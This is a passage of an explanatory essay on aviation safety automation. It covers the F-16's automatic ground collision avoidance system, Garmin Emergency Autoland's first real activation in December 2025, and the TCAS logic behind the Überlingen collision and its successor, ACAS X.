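The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of data about disoriented pilots flying into the ground. In 2003 it asked Colonel Pete Mapes, whose findings on fighter deaths appeared earlier, to review the decision. He told Airman Magazine that the study he received "did not have denominators and was not usable". It gave the number of accidents but not the hours flown, so nobody could calculate accident rates.

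Suppose, for example, that fighters have 20 fatal crashes into the ground in a decade and fly one million hours, while transports have 25 and fly five million. Transports have more crashes, but the fighters' rate is four times as high, at 2 per 100,000 hours compared with 0.5. On that basis, a device that only suits fighters looks like a good purchase.

Mapes rechecked the mishap reports and obtained the flying hours from the Air Force's training division. He concluded that this one technology addressed more than three quarters of deaths in fighter aircraft. Within a year he presented the case at a safety summit in Florida, claiming that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft.

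The published account doesn't include his rates, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Later figures partly support it. Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory both attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. Lockheed Martin puts its share of aircraft losses at 26% and the laboratory puts it at roughly half, perhaps because they use different years or fleets.

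Mapes had good numbers, but he probably also had an easier time once his superiors had a target to meet. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the programme's history from documents and from surveys and interviews with its engineers. By their account, the project ran short of Air Force money in 1996 and continued with Swedish help. In May 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their mishaps. A Pentagon safety council prepared a business case in 2005 and 2006 and found that fighters could meet the target only with this system. The council then contributed $2.5 million to start the programme that finished the research.

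Some resistance to the system was cultural. Test pilots told Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, that combat systems tend to get money before safety systems. The researchers also came across the idea that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". On that view, good pilots don't crash, so a good air force doesn't need the system. Its supporters responded by promoting it as a way to improve combat power as well as safety.

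The delay did harm, although nobody can say exactly how much. In 2001, Major Aaron George and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died when their F-16, which had no automatic pull-up system, flew into the ground. George belonged to the 416th Flight Test Squadron, which later tested the production system. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Chris Keithley, told Air Force Reserve Command that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

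### Has an equipped F-16 flown into the ground?

Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, claims that the system has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s, the newer production batches that received it first. If he is right, a working system should have kept any F-16 from hitting the ground when its pilot failed to pull up. Accident reports on two later crashes offer a way to check his claim.

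On 4 April 2018, a pilot of the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, died while practising an air show routine in Nevada. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reconstructs the flight second by second. The pilot flew upside down for 22 seconds, and the negative g pushed blood towards his head. His body reacted by slowing his heart and widening his blood vessels, which left him badly prepared for the high g that followed. He pulled into a descending half-loop, reached 8.56 g within five seconds, and passed out just afterwards.

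Recordings of 29 earlier flights showed that in this manoeuvre he usually eased off the negative g before pulling, which gave his heart time to speed up. His peak load averaged 7.1 g. This time he pushed to minus 2.06 g and then pulled at once.

The pilot lost consciousness about 3,510 feet above the ground, with the nose 68 degrees down and the jet falling about 640 feet per second. Under the F-16's dive recovery procedures, a safe pull-out at that angle was impossible below 2,300 feet, a height the jet passed less than two seconds after he blacked out. He woke about one second before impact and pulled back on the stick. The jet hit the ground with the stick at its limit, but it was banked at 89 degrees, so the wings were pulling it sideways and hardly up at all. The crash shows what may happen when a pilot wakes in a dive before any automated system has leveled the wings, and it supports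 the Safety Center's reasoning about the pilots who woke during their rescues.

Auto GCAS could perhaps have saved him, but the calculated margin is small. The height-loss formula from the previous section gives about 2,200 feet for a 5-g pull-up from that dive. Adding 1.5 seconds of falling brings the total to about 3,100 feet, a height the jet reached roughly half a second after he passed out. A working system would therefore have had a window of about a second and a half, less the time needed to roll upright.

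It is unknown whether the jet could have attempted one. The board does not mention Auto GCAS in its published report. It identifies the aircraft as an F-16CM without giving the production block, and does not state whether the jet carried the system, whether the pilot had switched it on, or whether it activated. A display team has an obvious reason to fly without the system, since its routine includes deliberate steep dives near the ground, but nothing in the report shows that the Thunderbirds did so. The impact destroyed the cockpit tape, the kind of recording that had settled the question for O'Sullivan's student. The crash-protected flight recorder, which stores warning messages as well as flight data, survived.

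The board named the pilot's loss of consciousness as the cause of the crash, and found that the preceding negative g and a less effective straining technique had contributed. The report doesn't explain why nothing pulled the jet up. The crash is consistent with Price's claim if the system was absent or off, but disproves it if the system was on and failed. In that case, the public record also omits the most important missed activation in the system's history.

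The second crash is clearer. An F-16 took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea on 6 May 2023, in rain and thick cloud, and partly lost electrical power 11 seconds later. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), the failure spread within half a minute to the inertial navigation system, the horizon lines on the head-up display, the radio and Auto GCAS. No warning messages appeared. The pilot noticed his speed and attitude readings were wrong and flew by eye through a short break in the clouds. Back in cloud, he tried the standby horizon, which disagreed with the main one and was also wrong. When he came out below the cloud, he was too low and too steep to recover, and he ejected at 710 feet, less than three minutes after take-off.

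The investigators blamed the power failure and the weather, and did not find the pilot at fault. They could not determine the cause of the power failure, because it might have been any piece of electrical equipment or stretch of wiring.

This pilot was disoriented near the ground in cloud and needed an automatic recovery. But the system depends on the same navigation data and electrical power as the instruments that had misled him, so it failed when they did. The investigators said the failure also prevented him from starting an automatic recovery himself.

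A designer who assumes that human and machine failures are independent will be too optimistic about such cases. The share of human failures that the system also misses (*m* in the first section's rule) may be tiny when the pilot is unconscious but the jet is working normally, and close to 100% when one electrical fault deprives both the pilot and the system of the information they need. Engineers who measure *m* only on jets without faults will underestimate it.

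The South Korean crash doesn't count against Price's claim, partly because of how controlled flight into terrain is defined. The term covers only crashes of working aircraft, and this one wasn't working. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in this category. A fault that disables the system, leaving the pilot unprotected, will often be serious enough to exclude the crash from the category, and so from the 98% figure.

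Two F-16 crashes in September 2026 have so far added little evidence about the system. *US F-16 Fighting Falcon Crashes In Michigan*, from Republic World, reports that a Texas Air National Guard F-16 crashed after a suspected bird strike and that the Guard wing is investigating. Ryan (2026) reports the other crash, at Spangdahlem Air Base in Germany, in *F-16 Accident At Spangdahlem Injures Pilot*. Both pilots ejected before impact, so neither seems to have been unconscious or unaware of the ground.

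Other F-16s didn't have the system for most of this period. Lockheed Martin expected the older Block 30 jets to get it in 2020, but the Safety Center later told Popular Science that installation on more than 300 of them would begin in early 2022.

### Why pilots leave it switched on

Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, so its record depends on their willingness to leave it on. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed 15 test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base online and then interviewed them for 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably, could watch the chevrons close before it acted, and recognised its roll and pull as the recovery they would have flown themselves.

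Koltai and colleagues, who probably studied the same 15 people, also spent time with them at work, at conferences and over meals. Pilots told the researchers that the system does not act sooner than they would. Some began to trust it before they flew with it, because they thought highly of the engineers. The interviewees also described older pilots as more reluctant than the generation that grew up with video games.

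A related survey asked how much automation people would accept on a scale of ten levels. Sixty-five percent of the test pilots and 80% of the 15 engineers whom Niedober and colleagues surveyed chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and must then tell the human what it did.

They were also the people most likely to approve, since many had spent years developing or testing the system. Mark Skoog, a researcher on all three papers, had worked on it himself. The survey of 142 operational pilots is a better test. It linked trust to human factors, to what the pilots had learned about the system and to their situation, but those categories are too broad for a designer to know what to change.

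News of the saves seems to have helped pilots trust the system. Few pilots will ever need a rescue, so most can learn that it works only from other people's flights. A writer for Fighter Sweep interviewed current and former F-16 pilots after the 2016 rescue and had yet to meet one who disliked the system. One of them, Colonel David Shoemaker, called the documented saves "impressive". The rescued student and O'Sullivan later went to Edwards, the base where the system was tested, at NASA's request. These stories are true, but they are a skewed sample, because a video of a rescue is shared much more widely than a report of a needless pull-up.

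Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that some might fly more aggressively because they expect a rescue, and might use the closing chevrons to judge how low they can go. They report no cases of this. If pilots did fly this way, the number of saves would rise even if flying became no safer, because diving closer to the ground gives the system more chances to save them. Crashes per flying hour would show whether flying had become safer.

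## Garmin Autoland and the emergency landing of December 2025

An F-16 pilot who passes out in a turn usually wakes within seconds of the g-forces easing, so the jet's computer can pull up and hand back control. A pilot who lacks oxygen can stay helpless for as long as the aircraft stays high, so a machine that takes over may have to fly for much longer, and perhaps land. Emergency Autoland, which the American avionics company Garmin makes for small aircraft, takes over, flies and lands by following written rules.

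### Why a pilot short of oxygen feels fine

At 18,000 feet, air pressure is about half what it is at sea level. The air is still 21% oxygen, but each breath contains half as much of it, and less passes into the blood. Aircraft that fly high therefore pump air into the cabin. If that air escapes, the pilot has a limited "time of useful consciousness", in which he can still do something sensible, such as putting on an oxygen mask. It runs out before he faints. Pilots usually learn figures like these:

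| Altitude | Time of useful consciousness |
|---|---|
| 18,000 ft | 20 to 30 minutes |
| 25,000 ft | 3 to 5 minutes |
| 30,000 ft | 1 to 2 minutes |
| 35,000 ft | 30 to 60 seconds |
| 40,000 ft | 15 to 20 seconds |

The figures vary between people, and a sudden loss of pressure can halve them.

A few minutes is plenty of time to put on a mask, but a pilot short of oxygen may not know he needs one. The urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood, and a pilot in thin air still breathes that out, so he may not feel short of breath. Judgement is among the first abilities to decline, and some people become cheerful and overconfident, so he may also misjudge his fitness to fly.

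Pilots can also miss the loss of pressure itself. In *He Says, She Says*, the flight instructors Joe and Deanna Casey give opposing views of Autoland's first emergency landing. Joe Casey describes secretly disabling the pressurisation before a training flight. His trainees usually climb without noticing until a warning light comes on at 10,000 feet. The worst of them then start pressing autopilot buttons without putting on a mask. Oxygen shortage is still mild at that height, so the people making these mistakes can mostly still think clearly.

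On 25 October 1999, the crew of a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart stopped answering controllers. The jet flew on for nearly four hours before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the crew, but could not determine why they hadn't received oxygen. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, the accident directly inspired Autoland.

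### From the button to the runway

Anyone aboard can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes two ways it can also start by itself on the first three aircraft types to carry it. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the system steadies it and checks whether the pilot responds. If the cabin pressure falls too low, a separate function, Emergency Descent Mode, brings the aircraft down to thicker air before the system makes the same check. If the system detects no response in either case, Autoland takes over.

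The computer holds the wings level, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while it chooses an airport. Franklin's *Emergency Autoland* (2021), an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, explains that the computer considers suitable airports within 200 nautical miles, each of which must have a published satellite navigation approach. It chooses based on runway length and width, distance, fuel, terrain and weather, giving preference to airports with a control tower but avoiding the very busiest. If the weather at the chosen airport deteriorates too far, it picks another. If it finds no suitable airport, it flies on and keeps searching.

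Meanwhile, Autoland sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday. Twenty-five seconds later, a synthetic voice announces "pilot incapacitation", the chosen runway and the minutes left until landing. It repeats this on the international emergency frequency and, near the airport, on the local one. Within 15 seconds of activation, the cockpit screens begin showing passengers what is happening, and a touchscreen lets them talk to controllers. Garmin designed that touchscreen partly to keep passengers' hands off the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button.

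The computer then flies the approach, lowers the flaps and landing gear, raises the nose just before touchdown, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines. It can't detect other aircraft or vehicles on the runway, doesn't check notices of closed runways, and can't follow a controller's instructions. It also can't abandon a bad approach and try again, according to The Air Current. Controllers therefore have to clear everything out of its way.

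A pilot can cancel Autoland and take back full control at any time. Franklin gives the example of a pilot who recovers from oxygen shortage well enough to land. This override is much more permissive than the F-16's, which locks the pilot out of roll during the pull-up. Autoland's override also relies on the pilot to judge his own recovery, although the descent to thicker air should make his judgment more reliable.

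### Certified for a flight that is already lost

The FAA certified Autoland in May 2020, first for the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. Airliners had landed automatically in fog for decades, but their systems need specially equipped airports and two or three copies of key equipment. The makers of these systems aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Garmin argued that the same standard would make Autoland too expensive for small aircraft, and that an emergency system didn't need to meet it.

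Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that losing the pilot is a "post-catastrophic" event, after which the chances of survival without Autoland are already low. American and European regulators largely agreed and relaxed some requirements. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would specify which ones, so outsiders can't say how much less reliable Autoland may be as a result.

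Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland crashed once in 1,000 landings. A passenger beside an unconscious pilot should still press the button immediately. Two healthy pilots whose own chance of crashing was one in 100,000 would face a hundred times that risk if they let Autoland land the plane unmonitored. A crew that watched closely could catch some of Autoland's errors, and an emergency could make the crew's own flying much less safe, so the real difference in risk might be far smaller, or Autoland might even be safer. But regulators had approved the system assuming that no crew was able to fly.

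The King Air's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA told The Air Current that partly incapacitated pilots may also use it. Separately, US rules let the pilot in command break any flight rule to the extent an emergency requires.

### Thirty-six minutes from Aspen

On 20 December 2025, two pilots took off from Aspen, Colorado, for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 with no passengers. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had fitted Autoland in February 2025, according to King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

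The most detailed account is *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), from AIN, a business aviation news service. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and that both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland then engaged automatically. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, which was already the pilots' destination, according to Niles in *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)*.

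The operator's statement doesn't explain why the check for a responsive pilot didn't prevent the take-over. The crew may have missed the prompt or deliberately let it run out, or the King Air's version may work differently from those in the FAA's overview. The answer matters for the design because a crew that deliberately let the prompt run out had chosen to defer to the system, but if there was no prompt, the system inferred incapacity from the cabin pressure alone.

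Another pilot in the area, Ryan Barstad, heard the automated broadcasts on the emergency frequency. He then heard someone who seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask report a loss of pressurisation. Some commenters on the early news stories doubted that the cabin had lost pressure. Barstad's account makes it unlikely that the operator invented the explanation afterwards, though it can't prove that the pressure loss occurred.

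The pilots had trouble reaching anyone else. AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* describes a recording made by Max Trescott, an aviation journalist who was flying nearby. In the recording, the crew were confused to find their radios locked on the emergency frequency, and another pilot explained that they couldn't change frequency unless they cancelled Autoland. The tower controller told other traffic that the King Air had no radio. He cleared it to land on any runway in case the crew could hear him, and closed the airport to other aircraft.

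The King Air flew a wide circle and landed at about 2:20 p.m., some 36 minutes after leaving Aspen. The pilots climbed out while the propellers were still turning. Nobody needed medical treatment, according to fire officials quoted by AOPA.

By then the synthetic voice had repeatedly announced that the pilot was incapacitated, and outlets including AvioRadar, in *Garmin Autoland saves an aircraft for the first time*, reported this as fact. Buffalo River Aviation later called such reports "incorrect" and attributed them solely to the automated messages. Autoland cannot examine a pilot. It responds to cabin pressure, erratic flight, a lack of response or a pressed button, and then announces that the pilot is incapacitated. "Pilot not responding" would be closer to what the computer can detect, though that would also have been wrong once the crew was awake and watching.

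### Should the pilots have switched it off?

The operator said the crew left Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. Garmin's system was also "all-or-nothing", so they couldn't take back the radios while leaving it to fly the plane. They monitored it and were ready to resume control if it malfunctioned.

Another argument, which the operator didn't make, supports the pilots' choice to leave Autoland in control. Pilots who have just lost cabin pressure have good reason to doubt their fitness to fly even if they feel fine, because a mask may leak or the oxygen supply may fail. Letting a working system continue protects against impairment they might not notice, and they can still intervene if they see it going wrong.

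Deanna Casey calls the decision "absolutely" right, but not the only right one. She probably wouldn't have made it herself, and she suspects that future training will teach pilots to switch the system off in such cases. When she teaches high-altitude flying, she tells pilots that the emergency is over once they have their masks on, though she admits this is a simplification.

Joe Casey thinks the crew should have flown the aircraft. In the thousands of rapid-decompression exercises he has run, the pilots who took the controls coped best, and those who turned first to the automation coped worst. That is one instructor's impression, and it applies only loosely to this flight, because his weakest trainees skipped their masks and pressed the wrong buttons, while this crew put on masks and left a working system alone. He finds no rule that the crew broke. He worries more that other pilots will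 learn to press a button when they should fly the aircraft themselves.

Commenters on Niles's article pointed out that the landing burdened other people. Controllers had to move traffic and close an airport, and emergency crews responded for two healthy people. If the pilots had taken over, they could have told the tower they were well and taxied off the runway.

The crew also lacked information they needed to supervise the landing. The Air Current found that the manual supplement describes Autoland only in general terms and doesn't mention that the system can't go around. Pilots who expected Autoland to abandon a bad approach might have waited too long to step in. The publication judged that if the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed, whether or not they had been told enough to monitor the system.

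The crew had the strongest reason to defer to Autoland in the first few minutes, when the emergency was new and they had cause to doubt their own fitness. That reason weakened as they descended into thicker air. One broadcast, made two miles from the airport, gave 19 minutes to landing, which left time to reconsider. Cloud and ice might still have justified staying with the automation, but the crew would then have been using Autoland to manage workload and weather, and Garmin had not designed it to do that for healthy pilots. A setting that let conscious pilots leave the flying to Autoland while they used their radios and corrected the false announcement would have removed much of the dilemma.

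### One activation in 2,500 aircraft

The FAA announced an investigation within days, as AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported. In a statement reposted on the Italian forum Aviazione Civile, the NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither agency appears to have published findings by mid-October 2026. Joe Casey had predicted that there would probably be no official investigation, since nobody was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged.

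Garmin has disclosed little more. A spokeswoman quoted in AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) said the company was learning from the event and the system had "performed as expected". The public still doesn't know whether the crew received a prompt, how long they waited, or whether Garmin will change the radio lock or the wording of the broadcasts.

More than 1,700 aircraft had Autoland at the time of the landing. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) puts the number at over 2,500 in October 2026, and *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counts only one recorded real-world activation.

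Joe Casey estimated that equipped aircraft had flown about 250,000 hours by December 2025, assuming each flew 150 hours a year. On the same assumption, the total is now around half a million. One F-16 test squadron counted three nuisance activations in 1,000 hours. At that rate, Autoland would have taken over needlessly about 1,500 times. The true number is almost certainly lower, but it may not be zero. Garmin called the Colorado flight the first use "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency", which doesn't rule out activations that pilots cancelled within seconds.

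Whether the Colorado flight counts as a nuisance activation depends on what the crew would have done without Autoland. The danger was real, but if they would have descended and landed safely, as Joe Casey suspects, the takeover wasn't needed and wouldn't count as a save by the standard the Air Force Safety Center applied to its F-16 pilots.

Autoland was designed for emergencies in which nobody aboard can fly. It has not yet been used in one, and a single success with a conscious crew can't establish how reliable it would be. Such emergencies do happen. In April 2009, a King Air B200 pilot developed an abnormal heart rhythm shortly after takeoff from an airport in Florida and died. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, a passenger took the controls and landed safely with the help of several air traffic controllers.

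## Airliner collision avoidance and the Überlingen crash

The F-16's ground collision system and Garmin's Autoland move the controls themselves, but the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners issues a spoken command to climb or descend, which a pilot carries out. It does this when two aircraft are about to collide. The pilots are awake and fit to fly, but two jets can approach each other at 12 nautical miles a minute, and neither crew knows what the other will do.

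A pilot still flies the avoidance manoeuvre, so the collision avoidance system does not take control of the aircraft. In practice this differs little from automatic control, because current rules expect the pilot to follow the system's instruction at once, even if an air traffic controller has just ordered the opposite. Regulators made this priority explicit after the Überlingen collision, in which one crew followed the system's instruction and the other followed the controller's.

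### How TCAS times a command

TCAS is a rule-based system that can detect only aircraft with working transponders, radios that reply automatically when another radio interrogates them. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the collision over Überlingen, explains that TCAS interrogates the aircraft around it and uses the reply time to calculate each one's distance. A directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the altitude.

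Every second, the computer estimates how long two aircraft have until they are closest to each other:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a warning ("traffic, traffic") when the time to closest approach falls below 48 seconds, and a command when it falls below 35. Time is a better trigger than distance because a gap of seven miles may leave half a minute or several minutes, depending on closing speed. According to FAA slides, TCAS also reacts when the distance itself gets too small, because two aircraft drifting together slowly can be very close with plenty of time left. TCAS issues no command if the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

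TCAS gives only vertical commands. "Climb, climb" or "descend, descend" calls for 1,500 feet per minute, and its calculations allow the pilot five seconds to start. The two aircraft's computers coordinate by radio so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If either direction would give enough separation, TCAS selects the one that keeps the aircraft from crossing each other's altitude.

The two jets that collided near Überlingen had been flying level at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, one about 50 feet above the other. According to TCAS data, they were closing at 718 knots, or about a fifth of a nautical mile per second.

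| | Distance apart | Time left at 718 knots | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9.94 nautical miles | 49.8 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Command | 7.11 nautical miles | 35.6 seconds | 35 seconds |

The times don't match the thresholds exactly, probably because the log has an entry only every two seconds and TCAS adjusts the distance slightly before dividing.

The command came 36 seconds before the aircraft collided. A pilot who took the full five seconds to react would need another three to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Holding that speed for the remaining 28 seconds would bring the aircraft's total change in altitude to about 740 feet. If both crews had obeyed, the jets would have passed nearly 1,500 feet apart.

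### The last fifty seconds

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots aboard was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. A Russian Tupolev 154 was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. Both crews were talking to the control centre in Zurich, where one controller was handling all the traffic. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years.

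Work on the radar system had also disabled the visual alert that would have shown the controller the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he didn't know it was off. The direct phone lines to neighbouring centres were down too. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict developing and tried eleven times to call him. He was handling a delayed Airbus on another screen and another radio frequency.

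The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for over a minute. A captain in training was flying, and the instructor beside him was in command. A third pilot, who had no duties on the flight, sat behind them. In the Boeing, the copilot had just left his seat to go to the lavatory.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warning | TCAS warning |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
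| 21:34:56 | TCAS command to descend | The pilot pushes the nose down just as TCAS commands a climb |
| 21:34:58 | The captain switches off the autopilot and descends | |
| 21:34:59 | | The third pilot points out the climb command, and the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS command to descend faster | |
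| 21:35:19 | The crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't hear | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS command to climb faster, which the third pilot again points out |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died.

Either descent alone would have prevented the collision. If the Tupolev had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Boeing, following its first command, would have passed about 740 feet below it. If the Boeing had stayed at that altitude, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. They collided because both descended at nearly the same rate.

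The controller could not have seen the Boeing's descent in time, because his radar screen updated only every 12 seconds and first showed it at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the impact. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and gone back to handling the Airbus. TCAS sent nothing to the ground, so he could learn of its command to the Boeing only by radio. The Boeing's pilots reported it, but both spoke at once, and a call from the Airbus drowned out the rest.

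### Why one crew obeyed the controller

The BFU believed the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. They were already worried about the other aircraft when he told them to descend, and they had begun to comply when TCAS issued a climb command. He then repeated his instruction, which ended the discussion in the cockpit. He also told them the other aircraft was ahead to the right when it was to the left, and the instructor seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky.

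The Tupolev pilots' manual gave conflicting guidance. It described the controller's instructions as the main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one, but elsewhere it forbade manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller's instructions came first. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" in choosing how to resolve a conflict. None of the Tupolev's pilots had practised with TCAS in a simulator, and according to their airline they had never received a real TCAS command.

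Nobody in the cockpit mentioned that the other aircraft had probably just received the opposite command. A pilot who does the opposite of a TCAS command also makes it dangerous for the other crew to follow theirs, whereas one who overrides the F-16's ground collision system mostly endangers himself. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final say, but argued that they have no better basis for deciding than TCAS does. That was clearly true here, since neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height by eye in the dark until it was too late.

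TCAS had one remaining way to separate the jets, which was to reverse its commands so that the Boeing climbed while the Tupolev kept descending. The version aboard could do this, but only under four conditions:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first command.
- At least four seconds remained before the collision.
- The new direction promised more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
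- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The two jets descended together within about 100 feet of each other, so the software never reversed the commands. Its designers had restricted reversals because frequent ones would have made pilots distrust the system. The command to descend faster then made things worse, because the Tupolev was probably already lower and the Boeing was now descending toward it.

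The investigators could explain all this because one memory chip survived. The crash destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's had stored data about both aircraft, and the manufacturer helped to read its damaged chip bit by bit. The investigators could also read the software's rule, and from its four conditions they could see which part of the design had kept the software from responding when a crew did the opposite of its command.

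### The warning from Japan

Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in the same way 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend, intending the instruction for a DC-10. TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The 747's captain saw the DC-10 in time and dived beneath it. The manoeuvre injured about 100 people in the 747, but everyone on both jets survived.

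The case gave investigators nearly everything they needed to foresee Überlingen. It happened in daylight, and unlike the Tupolev's crew, the captain could see well enough to correct the mistake at the last moment. Japan called for measures to prevent a repetition, but its investigators did not publish their final report until July 2002, days after the Überlingen collision, and the international rules had not changed by then. Even when investigators identify the right lesson, the change can come too late if another body has to make it.

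### Changing the rule and the software

On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision and 19 months before they finished their final report, the German investigators asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS commands whatever a controller said before, during or after them, unless the manoeuvre would itself be too dangerous. ICAO now ranks TCAS commands above the controller's, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's analysis of the crash. Under American guidance, as the NTSB (2026) summarises it, pilots should respond to a TCAS command immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions.

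If pilots must always obey TCAS, they will occasionally obey a bad command, for example when another aircraft's transponder reports the wrong altitude. But the rule also lets each crew predict what the other will do, which matters more here than in most emergencies because the manoeuvre only works if both crews do their part. BFU also wanted aircraft to send TCAS commands to controllers automatically, so that controllers wouldn't have to rely on crews to report them.

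Changing the software took longer. *TCAS II version 7.1*, a description of the update that followed, reports that monitoring in Europe had found several more cases in which the old software failed to reverse a command while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other. Typically one aircraft was following a controller's instructions or manoeuvring by eye. According to an FAA booklet, the new version improved the reversal logic for such vertical chases. European regulators gave airlines until December 2015 to install it on existing aircraft, more than 13 years after the collision.

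### How well pilots comply

The same monitoring showed that pilots did not always do what TCAS commanded, although the whole design assumes they will. The command "adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that they should climb or descend less steeply, but in many recorded cases they increased their vertical speed instead. The wording was partly to blame, because a busy pilot can't tell from "adjust" whether to increase or reduce vertical speed. Version 7.1 replaced the command with "level off, level off".

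These cases show that trained crews have misread a particular command, but not what share of all commands pilots get wrong. Calculating that share would require the total number of commands issued, and the lack of a similar total once delayed the F-16's system. It would also require a definition of compliance. A pilot who climbs after eight seconds instead of five, or who stays level because he can see the other aircraft, has not done what the software assumes, but he is much less dangerous than one who flies the opposite way.

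In 2009 Airbus introduced a function, first on the A380, that lets the autopilot fly the TCAS command while the pilots watch. This makes the manoeuvre a take-over, with the crew on the loop and able to disconnect the autopilot. The function removes slow reactions and misheard words, but the crew can still override it if they trust the controller over TCAS. In the same second that TCAS commanded the climb, the Tupolev's crew switched off their autopilot's pitch control to follow the controller, and they could have disconnected an Airbus-style function for the same reason.

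### ACAS X and the computed rule

The engineers who wrote TCAS chose its thresholds and conditions by hand, then revised them as accidents and monitoring revealed gaps. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed a different method for the FAA. They specified the outcomes to avoid and how aircraft tend to move, and a computer worked out the best command for every situation in advance.

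Each situation is a combination of a few values, such as the difference in height, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time left and the command already in force. For each situation, a statistical model gives the chances of what will happen in the next second, including the chance that a pilot responds late or not at all. Every outcome has a penalty, which is enormous for a near-collision, small for a command and somewhat larger for a reversal.

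The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the cost is known, and works backwards one second at a time. In symbols, the lowest expected cost J from a situation s is

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

where a is a possible action (including doing nothing), c is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that the next situation will be s′. The computer stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation from its sensors and looks up which action is cheapest. This is the comparison of expected harms from the first section, repeated for a vast number of situations.

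The numbers below are invented. The penalty is 10,000 units for a collision and 10 for a command. The penalty for waiting also accounts for a command that may become necessary later.

| Invented example | Wait another second | Issue the command now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds left | 0.05% risk of collision (5) + later command (3) = 8 | 0.01% risk (1) + command (10) = 11 | Wait |
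| 15 seconds left | 0.30% risk of collision (30) + later command (5) = 35 | 0.05% risk (5) + command (10) = 15 | Command |

The decision to issue the command with 15 seconds left follows from the costs and probabilities, not from a written rule, so it changes with them. If a command cost 60 units instead of 10, the expected cost of later commands would rise in proportion, and waiting would have a slightly lower expected cost at 15 seconds too (60, against 65 for issuing the command).

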